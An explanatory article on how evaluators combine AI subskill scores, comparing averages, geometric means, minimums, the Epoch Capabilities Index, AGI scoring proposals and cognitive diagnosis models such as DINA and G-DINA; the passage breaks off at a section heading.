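# Compensatory and conjunctive aggregation of subskills in measuring AI capabilities

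## When strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another

Most capabilities that people care about depend on several smaller ones, called subskills. A cyberattack, for example, usually requires finding a flaw in someone's software, writing code to exploit it, and moving through the network without setting off an alarm. Judging the larger capability from its subskills requires a rule for combining them. A compensatory rule, such as an average, lets strength in one subskill make up for weakness in another. Under a conjunctive rule, a system must have every required subskill to count as having the capability. Decision researchers and specialists in educational testing have studied both kinds of rule for decades. AI evaluators face the same choice whenever they turn a set of scores into one number or verdict.

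Suppose an evaluator scores two AI systems from 0 to 100 on three subskills, all required for the same job. System A gets 90, 90 and 10, and System B gets 63 on all three. Their averages are almost the same, 63.3 for A and 63 for B, but their lowest scores are 10 and 63. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether A and B are similar, if one compares the averages and the other compares the lowest scores.

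### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Average of the three scores | 63.3 | 63 |
| Partially compensatory | Geometric mean (cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 43.3 | 63 |
| Conjunctive | Lowest score | 10 | 63 |
| Disjunctive | Highest score | 90 | 63 |

The average is compensatory because A's two 90s make up for its 10. A point gained on any subskill raises the average by the same amount.

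A strict conjunctive rule gives only a pass or a fail. If the job needs at least 60 on every subskill, B passes and A fails, whatever A scores on the first two subskills. A graded version uses the lowest subskill score as the overall score. A disjunctive rule requires success on only one subskill. If that means scoring at least 80 on any one of them, A passes and B fails. That rule would be strange for this job, but it fits cases where the subskills are alternative routes to the same end, such as getting into a network through either a stolen password or a software flaw.

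Partially compensatory rules give scores between the average and the minimum. The geometric mean, one of a family called power means, gives A a score of about 43. A's strengths raise its score well above 10, but it is still far below B's.

Writers often use "noncompensatory" to mean "conjunctive", but the term is broader. *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (2022) gives the definition used in decision research, where a strategy is compensatory if it permits trade-offs among attributes and noncompensatory if it doesn't. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) lists eight noncompensatory processes from the literature on how people choose, and the conjunctive rule is one of them. Another is the lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important attribute and moves to the next one only to break a tie. If the first subskill is the most important,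 a lexicographic rule picks A by 90 to 63 without using the 10, even though a conjunctive rule rejects A.

Fields also disagree about whether disjunctive rules, under which any one skill is enough, are compensatory. Decision researchers count them as noncompensatory. In cognitive diagnosis, the branch of testing that infers which skills a person has mastered, *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) classes the disjunctive model as compensatory, and *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* labels it "fully compensatory". Both usages make sense, because having one skill makes up for lacking the others, but more of one skill can't be gradually traded for less of another. *Deterministic Input, Noisy Mixed Modeling for Identifying Coexisting Condensation Rules* uses safer vocabulary, treating conjunctive,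 disjunctive and compensatory models as separate classes.

### Tasks, summaries and verdicts

A combination rule can describe how subskills produce success on a task, how an evaluator summarises scores, or how someone makes a decision. The same rule need not apply to all three.

How subskills combine to produce success depends on the task, not on the evaluator's preferences. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example at each extreme. Someone who is bad at remembering to do things later can compensate by planning in a structured way, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive a car without having learned the actions involved. Evaluators can find out which example a given task resembles by observing how people or systems with known weaknesses perform on it.

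By contrast, the evaluator chooses how a summary score combines subskills. Prunty and colleagues use two rules in one study. To explain whether an AI system passes a test item, they combine its capabilities with a formula that gives more weight to the weakest one. To rate how well the system suits a kind of work, they use a geometric mean, which lets strengths make up for more of a weakness. They describe this second choice as an assumption made at the decision stage, not a property of the measurement. Their grounds for the first formula are also limited. They chose it because it did well at recovering the known profiles of simulated systems, and they leave open whether real tasks behave that way.

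Judging whether an AI system is good enough depends partly on values. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes a hypothetical law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant. The firm requires evidence that the rate of serious defects in memos is below 3% after a lawyer's review, and it requires every citation in the final memos to lead to a source. Correct statements of law elsewhere in the memos can't offset one citation that doesn't. Reynolds calls the second requirement a decision constraint, because finding no bad citations in 200 memos doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Test data can't determine which trade-offs the firm should refuse, so the firm has to decide that itself. An AI developer makes the same sort of decision when it sets a threshold for dangerous capability.

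Evaluators can average the scores on a conjunctive task, and they often have good reasons to. But in the earlier example of a job that needs at least 60 on every subskill, A has a slightly higher average than B, even though B can do the job and A can't. If A's developer raises its two strong subskills from 90 to 100, the average rises to 70 and A still fails. If the developer instead raises the weak subskill from 10 to 60, the average rises to 80 and A can do the job. The average accurately measures the general level of the scores, but it doesn't show how they are distributed across the subskills, which determines whether A can do the job.

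Adding up item scores loses a lot of information even when there are few items. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, relay the example of an index with three items, each on a five-point scale. The answers can form 125 patterns, but the totals can take only 13 values, from 3 to 15 (the review says 15 values).

Reynolds reports a similar effect in data on AI benchmarks. The experimenters added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change in the average score was under one percentage point, while the median size of the change on individual questions was nearly seven, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The same cancellation can occur when subskill scores are averaged. Reynolds recommends that evaluators keep results at whatever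 level of detail a later claim will need.

### Whether the parts are interchangeable

How much an average loses depends on what the scores are scores of. Measurement specialists distinguish two cases.

In reflective measurement, one underlying ability or condition causes all the scores. Avila and colleagues use melancholia as their example: depressed mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep are all signs of it. In symbols, each score is

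y_i = λ_i η + ε_i

where η is the underlying condition, λ_i is how strongly it affects score i, and ε_i is error. Adding the scores up is a sensible thing to do here, because the errors tend to cancel and the common cause remains. The scores should correlate strongly, dropping one of them should leave the meaning of the total alone, and giving them different weights makes little difference.

If A's three scores were reflective in this sense, its 10 would look like a fluke or a faulty test, since the same ability produced the two 90s. Taking the minimum would be a mistake, because it would keep only the score that error had lowered the most.

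In formative measurement the scores make up the construct. Losing a job, getting divorced and a death in the family all add to life stress, but nobody expects them to arrive together. The usual equation is

η = γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + … + ζ

where the x's are the components, each γ is the contribution of one component, and ζ stands for whatever the list leaves out. Removing a component now changes what the total means. A high score on one component can also disappear among low scores on the rest, which Avila and colleagues describe as a cancellation effect.

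*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) discusses an organisation's technological, managerial and learning capabilities. A reflective model may be right if these are all signs of one general capability, but a formative or composite model is easier to defend if they are resources that together constitute capability and can't substitute for one another. Kruasom argues that high correlations don't settle the question, because scores can also move together for incidental reasons such as shared wording or a shared environment. The three subskills of a cyberattack look much more like resources that can't substitute for one another, since an attacker who can't find a flaw gains nothing from being good at exploiting flaws.

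But the formative equation above is a weighted sum, which is compensatory, so calling a capability formative doesn't make it conjunctive. Avila and colleagues recommend weights for formative measures so that each component keeps its due importance. Weights do help a little, but they don't make any component indispensable. If the third subskill counts for half the total, A drops to 50 and B stays at 63. But a system scoring 100, 100 and 30 would get 65 and beat B, even though it would fail a job that needs 60 on every subskill.

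*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* reports that some methodologists would abandon formative measurement because they think its constructs have no stable empirical meaning and lack internal coherence. The paper defends these constructs as aggregates tailored to a purpose. That defence suits capability measurement fairly well, since the subskills that make up "can carry out a cyberattack" depend on the attack.

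### Why uneven abilities raise the stakes

Prunty and colleagues point out that employers test the skills that set candidates apart and assume that all candidates share a foundation of basic abilities. An employer hiring a bookkeeper, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a folder still exists after someone puts it in a drawer. For adult humans, the assumption is mostly safe. The job may well be conjunctive, but the candidate nearly always has the untested subskills, so an average of the tested ones is a decent guide. AI systems don't share such a foundation. A system can know more facts than any person and still lack something that no one thought to test. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), it can make a model hard to use productively even when the model is very good on average.

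People's abilities also tend to rise together, but the scores of AI systems are even more strongly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that a single statistical component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of cognitive tests. Across 19 language models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively across 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.79.

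Part of this is progress over time, since early models are bad at everything and later ones are better. The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer finds that the share fell from 92% to 64% once models trained for long reasoning arrived, but the later figure is based on four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, with exceptions such as models that are strong at coding and weak at vision.

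These correlations are compatible with jagged profiles because they compare systems with one another. They measure whether systems that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on another, but not whether any score is high enough for a job. Suppose three systems score 80, 80 and 6; 85, 85 and 8; and 90, 90 and 10 on the same three subskills. Every pair of subskills correlates perfectly, yet all three systems score very low on the third.

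Real profiles look somewhat like that. Prunty and colleagues estimated eight broad capabilities for six Google and OpenAI models, none of them at today's frontier, and found profiles of much the same shape. On a scale where each unit is one step in the difficulty of a test item, factual knowledge averaged 5.59 and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) averaged 0.29. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain, because a step on one capability isn't necessarily as hard as a step on another, and the tests separated object permanence poorly from other abilities.

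When all the systems share the same weak spots, the choice of aggregation rule has little effect on their ranking. Prunty and colleagues varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses in their suitability scores, and an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orderings of the six models stayed the same. The choice matters far more when judging whether a system can do a job at all, or whether it can do what a person with the same average score could.

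A product built around an AI model doesn't always share the model's weaknesses. People find ways around their own failings. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a procrastinating student who works twice as hard after getting a D. Other software can do some of this for a model. Prunty and colleagues tested models without such software, but they note that a program that tracks background state would in effect supply the object permanence the model lacks.

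## Averages, geometric means and minimums as summary scores

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family of formulas, the power means. For n scores x_1 to x_n that count equally, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, M_p is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it contains 1/0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so mathematicians define M_0 as the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Unless all the scores are equal, a lower p gives a lower result.

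Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one component can replace another. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) show that this elasticity is 1/(1 − p) for a power mean. They also give the rate of exchange between two scores. With equal weights, making up for a small loss on score j takes (x_k/x_j)^(1−p) times as many points on score k. The table applies both formulas to systems A (90, 90 and 10) and B (63 on all three) from the previous section.

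| p | Power mean | Elasticity | System A | System B | Points on one of A's 90s needed per point lost from its 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Infinite | 63.3 | 63 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 1 | 43.3 | 63 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 24.5 | 63 | 81 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 10 | 63 | No number is enough |

The last column holds only for very small losses, and larger ones take more to offset than it shows. If A's weak score drops from 10 to 9, one of its 90s has to rise to 100 to keep the geometric mean unchanged. Raising that 90 by any amount would not restore the harmonic mean.

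B's scores are equal, so its rate of exchange starts at one to one under every rule except the minimum. The choice of p therefore matters mostly for uneven profiles. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tried 17 methods on invented data for ten countries, and most of the rankings were similar. The differences mainly involved countries with unbalanced profiles and methods that derived their weights from the data.

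A practical drawback of using the minimum as a summary score is that it depends on a single measurement, usually one that came out too low by chance. Suppose a system's true level is 60 on each of ten subskills, and the tests have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the ten scores will usually be within two points of 60. The lowest score will be about 52 on average, and lower still with more subskills at the same true level.

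### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. The index combines a country's scores for health, education and income. After the change, a country could no longer offset points lost to very poor health with the same number of points on income.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula gave longer lives too little weight in poor countries compared with rich ones. The arithmetic behind his objection applies to any geometric mean. If a country scores 0.50 for health, 0.40 for education and 0.05 for income, raising its income score to 0.06 would allow its health score to fall to 0.42 without lowering the index. Under the old formula, the same income gain could make up for a loss of only 0.01 on health.

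The same thing can happen with AI systems. If A's developer raises its weakest score from 10 to 20, one of its 90s can fall to 45 and the geometric mean will stay at 43.3. A geometric mean penalizes low scores heavily, but it also lets small gains on the weakest subskill offset large losses elsewhere. It rules a system out completely only when a score is exactly zero, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out. An evaluator who wants to guarantee a minimum level on every subskill has to set that level separately.

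### Scoring general intelligence

The dispute over averages reached AI in 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that has at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities built on a century of test data. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

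GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 90% for general knowledge, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score "could be misleading". They write that a system that scores 90% but has no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts up.

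But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe real compensation. Developers make up for missing memory by giving a model very long texts to work from, and for unreliable recall by connecting it to a search tool. The researchers consider these workarounds inefficient and brittle, and expect the first to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. The workarounds do help on shorter tasks, so a rule that allowed no compensation would be wrong too.

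Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system look general while it fails completely in an essential domain. His alternative is to calculate the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and average the results:

overall score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
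| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. He argues that averaging over p avoids both extremes, since the arithmetic mean hides failures and the harmonic mean reduces real but uneven progress to zero. But the overall score depends on the chosen range of p, which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores zero in the lowest quarter of that range, from p = −0.5 downwards, so starting the range at −0.5 would have given it a higher overall score.

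### How much depends on one zero

A geometric mean that includes a zero is normally zero, but GPT-5 has a zero and still gets 16% because Fourati replaces any score below 0.000001 with that number, which he calls a floor. The size of the floor greatly affects the result.

Recalculating the results requires the ten domain scores, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 50, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The 50, for working memory, is the value that gives an average of 58. With Fourati's floor, these scores reproduce his results. Larger floors give much higher results.

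| Floor (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 58% | 31% | 1% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 39% | 9% | 36% |

With ten domains, raising the floor a thousandfold roughly doubles the geometric mean, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati's formula takes scores from 0 to 100, but it produces the 16% figure only if the floor is applied to scores from 0 to 1. On the 0–100 scale, the same floor would give about 10%.

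Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. By that standard 0.000001 is far too low, because Hendrycks and colleagues score each domain in whole points out of ten and so cannot distinguish a millionth from a hundredth. If GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 50%, while its average would rise only from 58% to 59%.

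Fourati also simulates a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%. He takes this large improvement as a sign that modest progress on the weakest abilities raises the overall score disproportionately. But nearly all of the gain would come from raising memory storage from zero to 10%.

The way evaluators divide cognition into domains has a similar effect. Storing memories and retrieving them are separate domains here. If they were one domain with a score of 20%, GPT-5 would have no zero, and its geometric mean over nine domains would be 55%. Its average would rise only four points, to 62%. Fourati notes that the domain scores are averages of scores on narrower abilities, and that GPT-5's 70% for reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean. The 19% has the same problem, because one of the narrower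 scores is zero, and a floor of 0.01 raises it to 48%.

So the 16% and the 24% are not good estimates of how capable GPT-5 was. There is much better evidence that its profile was uneven, but that unevenness was already visible in the ten scores.

### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

To support his measure, Fourati compares it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 High about 10%, both closer to the 24% GPT-5 gets on his measure than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. Similarly, GPT-4 gets 7% on his measure and scored about 6% on a set of difficult reasoning questions.

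This is weak evidence. It covers only two models, and the ten domain scores describe GPT-5 in its automatic mode, not the Pro or High versions that were tested on the puzzles. With a floor of 0.01, the overall score would be 36%, twice GPT-5 Pro's score on the puzzles. There is also no reason to expect the two percentages to match, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles.

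Fourati's other application of the measure doesn't show the same agreement. He treats 17 benchmarks as 17 abilities, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% overall but only 31.1% on one of them, ARC-AGI-2.

Progress since then has made a close match even harder to defend. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026. Under Fourati's measure, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38%. GPT-5.5 could come close to 85% on this measure only if none of its domain scores were near zero, and it is unclear whether any are. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

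The 17 benchmarks are a better example of the rule making a difference, because none of the scores is zero. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%), but Claude has the higher geometric mean (42.3% against 39.7%). The main cause is a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Whether that result should decide the order depends on whether the intended job involves using a screen.

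### Units, zeros and scales

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms of the scores. Averaging log scores is therefore fully compensatory on the log scale but only partially compensatory on the original scale, so da Silva Vieira and colleagues apply these labels to a formula and its score scale together.

Changing the scale can also favour uneven profiles. Suppose A's scores are success rates and the evaluator converts them to odds, so that two become 9 to 1 and the third becomes 1 to 9. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives A a success rate of 67.5%, compared with B's 63%. With the same test results, A is nearly equal to B when the evaluator averages plain percentages, far behind when they average the logarithms of the percentages, and clearly ahead when they average the logarithms of the odds.

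Percentages are only one reasonable scale for scores. An increase from 98% to 99% halves a system's failure rate, while an increase from 50% to 51% hardly changes that rate. Which improvement is bigger depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Each rule also requires something different of the scores. An arithmetic mean needs a common unit, so that a point on one subskill is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose a harder test halves every system's score on the first subskill. A's average falls to 48.3 and B's to 52.5, so B moves ahead although neither system has changed. A geometric mean avoids this problem, because halving one subskill's scores lowers every system's result by the same percentage, but it needs a meaningful zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, or zero if the evaluator subtracts the expected gain from guessing, and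 the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to the difference. The minimum needs levels that are comparable across subskills, so that a 10 for evading detection can be called worse than a 63 for finding flaws.

Reynolds argued in July 2026 that evaluators should distinguish the question of units, which he calls commensurability, from two other questions that composite scores tend to blur together. Two scores are commensurable if a difference in one means the same as an equal difference in the other. Putting a legal score and a mathematical score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them commensurable. Neither does giving them equal weights, which doesn't even guarantee equal influence, because a component on which systems vary widely will do more to separate the systems.

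Reynolds thinks it can be acceptable for a descriptive index to let gains on one component offset failures on another. He thinks it is not acceptable when the intended use has a bottleneck or an error that nobody will tolerate, such as the untraceable citation in his law firm example.

A score is projectible if it supports claims about cases beyond those tested. Reynolds describes an experiment in which Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires designed for people and compared the results with the models' behaviour on matching tasks. The questionnaires were moderately reliable, but they ranked the models wrongly. For sexism and racism, the ranking by questionnaire ran in the opposite direction to the ranking by behaviour.

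Lowering p only reduces compensability. Fourati's measure does not establish that ten points for speed are worth ten points for reasoning, or that the total predicts performance on new tasks. Conversely, Reynolds notes that a score may predict one particular outcome well without measuring any single ability.

### One ability behind many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another approach to the problem of units. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how hard each benchmark is and uses that to put models on a common scale. The index covered 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

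expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4, a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% where the slope is 0.08 and 72% where it is 0.21. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

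Unlike an average, the index can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough benchmarks overlap, and it gives more credit for a good score on a hard benchmark than for the same score on an easy one. Zeros also distort it less than they distort a geometric mean. Epoch AI still raises scores below 0.001 to that value, but it fits a single capability estimate to all of a model's results instead of multiplying the scores together. The AGI scores above are already dated by this measure. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, more than 12 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the two fixed values are arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

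The method assumes reflective measurement, in which one underlying ability produces all the scores. Suppose A and B took three benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope. A least-squares fit of one capability to each system would predict 63.3% for A on every benchmark and 63% for B, and would treat A's score of 10% as error.

Because the formula gives each model a single capability number, it also implies that a model expected to beat another on one benchmark is expected to beat it on all of them. This is often roughly true. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, although the lowest was 0.46, and the figures are somewhat inflated because every benchmark contributes to the index.

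Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single summary score leaves out. In the data behind the index, one component accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second, much smaller component distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of these models were versions of Claude, hence the name. The second component is modest evidence for a separate ability, because it was only borderline significant and the analysis had to fill in many missing scores.

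The same article offers two explanations for the dominant component. There may be one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference would show in a subskill that nobody is trying to improve, which should rise with the index if there is one deep ability but could otherwise stay flat.

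A weakness that all models share is especially hard to see. If every model does badly on a benchmark, the fit assigns that benchmark a high difficulty, and no model's estimated capability falls much. Indices for separate domains don't solve this. Epoch AI publishes versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. But Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these versions can't show that one domain is progressing more slowly than another over the long term.

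The general index also has limited coverage. It includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce the cybersecurity version, which still gives each model a single number.

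## Models in which a skill is either mastered or not

A single score can't show which subskill an AI system lacks. Teachers have the same problem with test scores, and cognitive diagnosis began as an attempt to solve it. In the 1980s Kikumi Tatsuoka, a specialist in educational testing, looked for ways to infer from pupils' answers which errors they were making. Her best-known example is subtracting fractions. *Sequential Gibbs Sampling Algorithm for Cognitive Diagnosis Models with Many Attributes* (2020) analyses answers to fraction subtraction problems from 536 middle school students. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2022) lists eight skills needed for the 20 problems in the test, such as converting a whole number to a fraction.

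A pupil working out 3 − 2⅕, for instance, has to turn one of the three wholes into five fifths before subtracting. Suppose two pupils each get 12 of the 20 items right, but one can't do that conversion and the other can't find a common denominator. A teacher couldn't tell from their totals that they need different lessons.

### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

These models rely on a table called the Q-matrix, which Tatsuoka introduced in 1983. Each row is a test item and each column is a skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models for the TIMSS 2007 fourth grade mathematics assessment* (Yamaguchi and Okada, 2018) gives an example in which 103 + 203 requires only addition and subtraction, while 21 ÷ 7 − 8 × 4 also requires multiplication and division.

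Each person has a mastery profile, a list with a 1 for every skill the person has mastered and a 0 for every other skill. If 60 points counted as mastery, System A from the earlier sections (90, 90 and 10) would have the profile 1, 1, 0, and System B (63 on all three) would have 1, 1, 1. Nobody can observe the profiles directly, so the model estimates them from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which requires an assumption about how skills produce answers.

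The standard conjunctive assumption is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, gave it that name, though other researchers had studied the same model since the 1970s. For one person and one item, the model first works out whether the person has everything the item requires:

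η = α_1^(q_1) × α_2^(q_2) × … × α_K^(q_K)

Here α_k is 1 if the person has skill k, and q_k is the item's entry for that skill in the Q-matrix. The product η is 1 if the person has all the required skills and 0 if even one is missing. Skills that the item doesn't require drop out, because anything to the power of zero is 1 (including, by convention, zero). The chance of a correct answer is then

P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

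where s is the slip parameter, the chance that someone with all the required skills still answers wrongly, and g is the guess parameter, the chance that someone without them answers correctly. Take an item that requires three skills and has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. A person with all three skills has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly. A person with two of them has a 0.2 chance, and so does a person with none. System A would succeed 20% of the time on this item and System B 90% of the time.

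The names "slip" and "guess" are a little misleading. Junker and Sijtsma warn that real slipping and guessing may be the least important reasons for unexpected answers. Poor wording, an inadequate Q-matrix or a different way of solving the problem can also produce them.

The conjunctive rule also limits what we can learn about a person from an answer. If a pupil is known to have two of the three skills, a correct answer multiplies the odds that she has the third by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a wrong answer divides them by 8. But if she lacks one of the other two, her answer gives no information about the third, because her chance of success is 0.2 whether or not she has it. A test therefore needs some items that isolate each skill.

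Junker and Sijtsma tried the model on 417 young schoolchildren who had to reason that if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Other tasks used disks and balls. The proposed skills were reasoning about length, size and weight, plus three levels of working memory. For seven of the nine tasks, a correct answer multiplied the odds that a child had a skill by between 0.55 and 1.85, which is very weak evidence. In two of those seven, a correct answer counted slightly against having the skill. A model with a single ability fitted the same data very well, but Junker and Sijtsma point out that a teacher still couldn't use it to find out whether a particular child could reason about weight.

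### Rules that are less strict

The DINO model is the disjunctive counterpart of DINA, with an "or" gate in place of the "and" gate. Templin and Henson proposed it in 2006 for measuring psychological disorders, where any one of several underlying tendencies may be enough to produce a symptom. A person with at least one of the required skills succeeds with probability 1 − s, and a person with none succeeds with probability g.

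In an additive model, each mastered skill raises the chance of success by a fixed amount, regardless of the other skills. If the chance on the example item is 0.2 with no skills and 0.9 with all three, and the skills matter equally, each one adds about 0.23.

The reduced reparameterized unified model, or reduced unified model for short, starts from the other end. A person with all the skills has the highest chance of success, π, and each missing skill multiplies it by a penalty r between 0 and 1:

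P = π × r_1^(1 − α_1) × r_2^(1 − α_2) × r_3^(1 − α_3)

With π = 0.9 and equal penalties of about 0.61, this model also gives someone with no skills a 0.2 probability of success. The related linear logistic model adds the skills' effects on the log-odds of success. All five models can therefore agree for people with none or all of the skills and differ only for people with some of them.

| Skills mastered | DINA | Reduced unified | Additive | Linear logistic | DINO |
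|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rules all predict the same test results for people who have every skill or none, so only results from people who have some but not all of the skills can show which rule is right.

Under the reduced unified model, the last skill acquired raises the chance of success the most. The first skill adds 0.13, the second 0.21 and the third 0.35. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Second Language Listening Comprehension Test* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2021) classes the model as noncompensatory, while *Inferential Item-Fit Evaluation in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (Sorrel, Abad and colleagues, 2017) groups it with the additive models because it is additive on a log scale.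 Like the geometric mean, it is best described as partially compensatory. The degree of compensation depends on the penalties. If each penalty were 0.22, a person lacking one skill would succeed only 20% of the time, as under DINA.

### One model that contains the others

In 2011 the psychometrician Jimmy de la Torre published a general version of DINA, called G-DINA, that makes no prior choice among these rules. For an item that requires two skills, it is

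P = δ_0 + δ_1 α_1 + δ_2 α_2 + δ_12 α_1 α_2

The baseline δ_0 is the chance of success with neither skill. The main effects δ_1 and δ_2 are what each skill adds alone, and the interaction δ_12 is what having both adds beyond δ_1 + δ_2. An item with three skills has three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Including the baseline, it has eight parameters, one for each combination of skills.

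Each simpler model restricts these parameters. The values below are for a two-skill item that again runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and in which both skills matter equally.

| Model | Baseline | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Reduced unified | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
| DINO | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.70 |

The interaction shows where an item lies between the extremes. It is large and positive if one skill is useless without the other, zero if the skills contribute independently, and negative if the second skill adds little for someone who already has the first. An evaluator can therefore estimate the rule for each item instead of assuming it, which matters because items in the same test can follow different rules. According to *Deterministic Input, Noisy Mixed Modeling for Identifying Coexisting Condensation Rules*, experts usually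 fix the rule when they write the items.

### Testing the rule item by item

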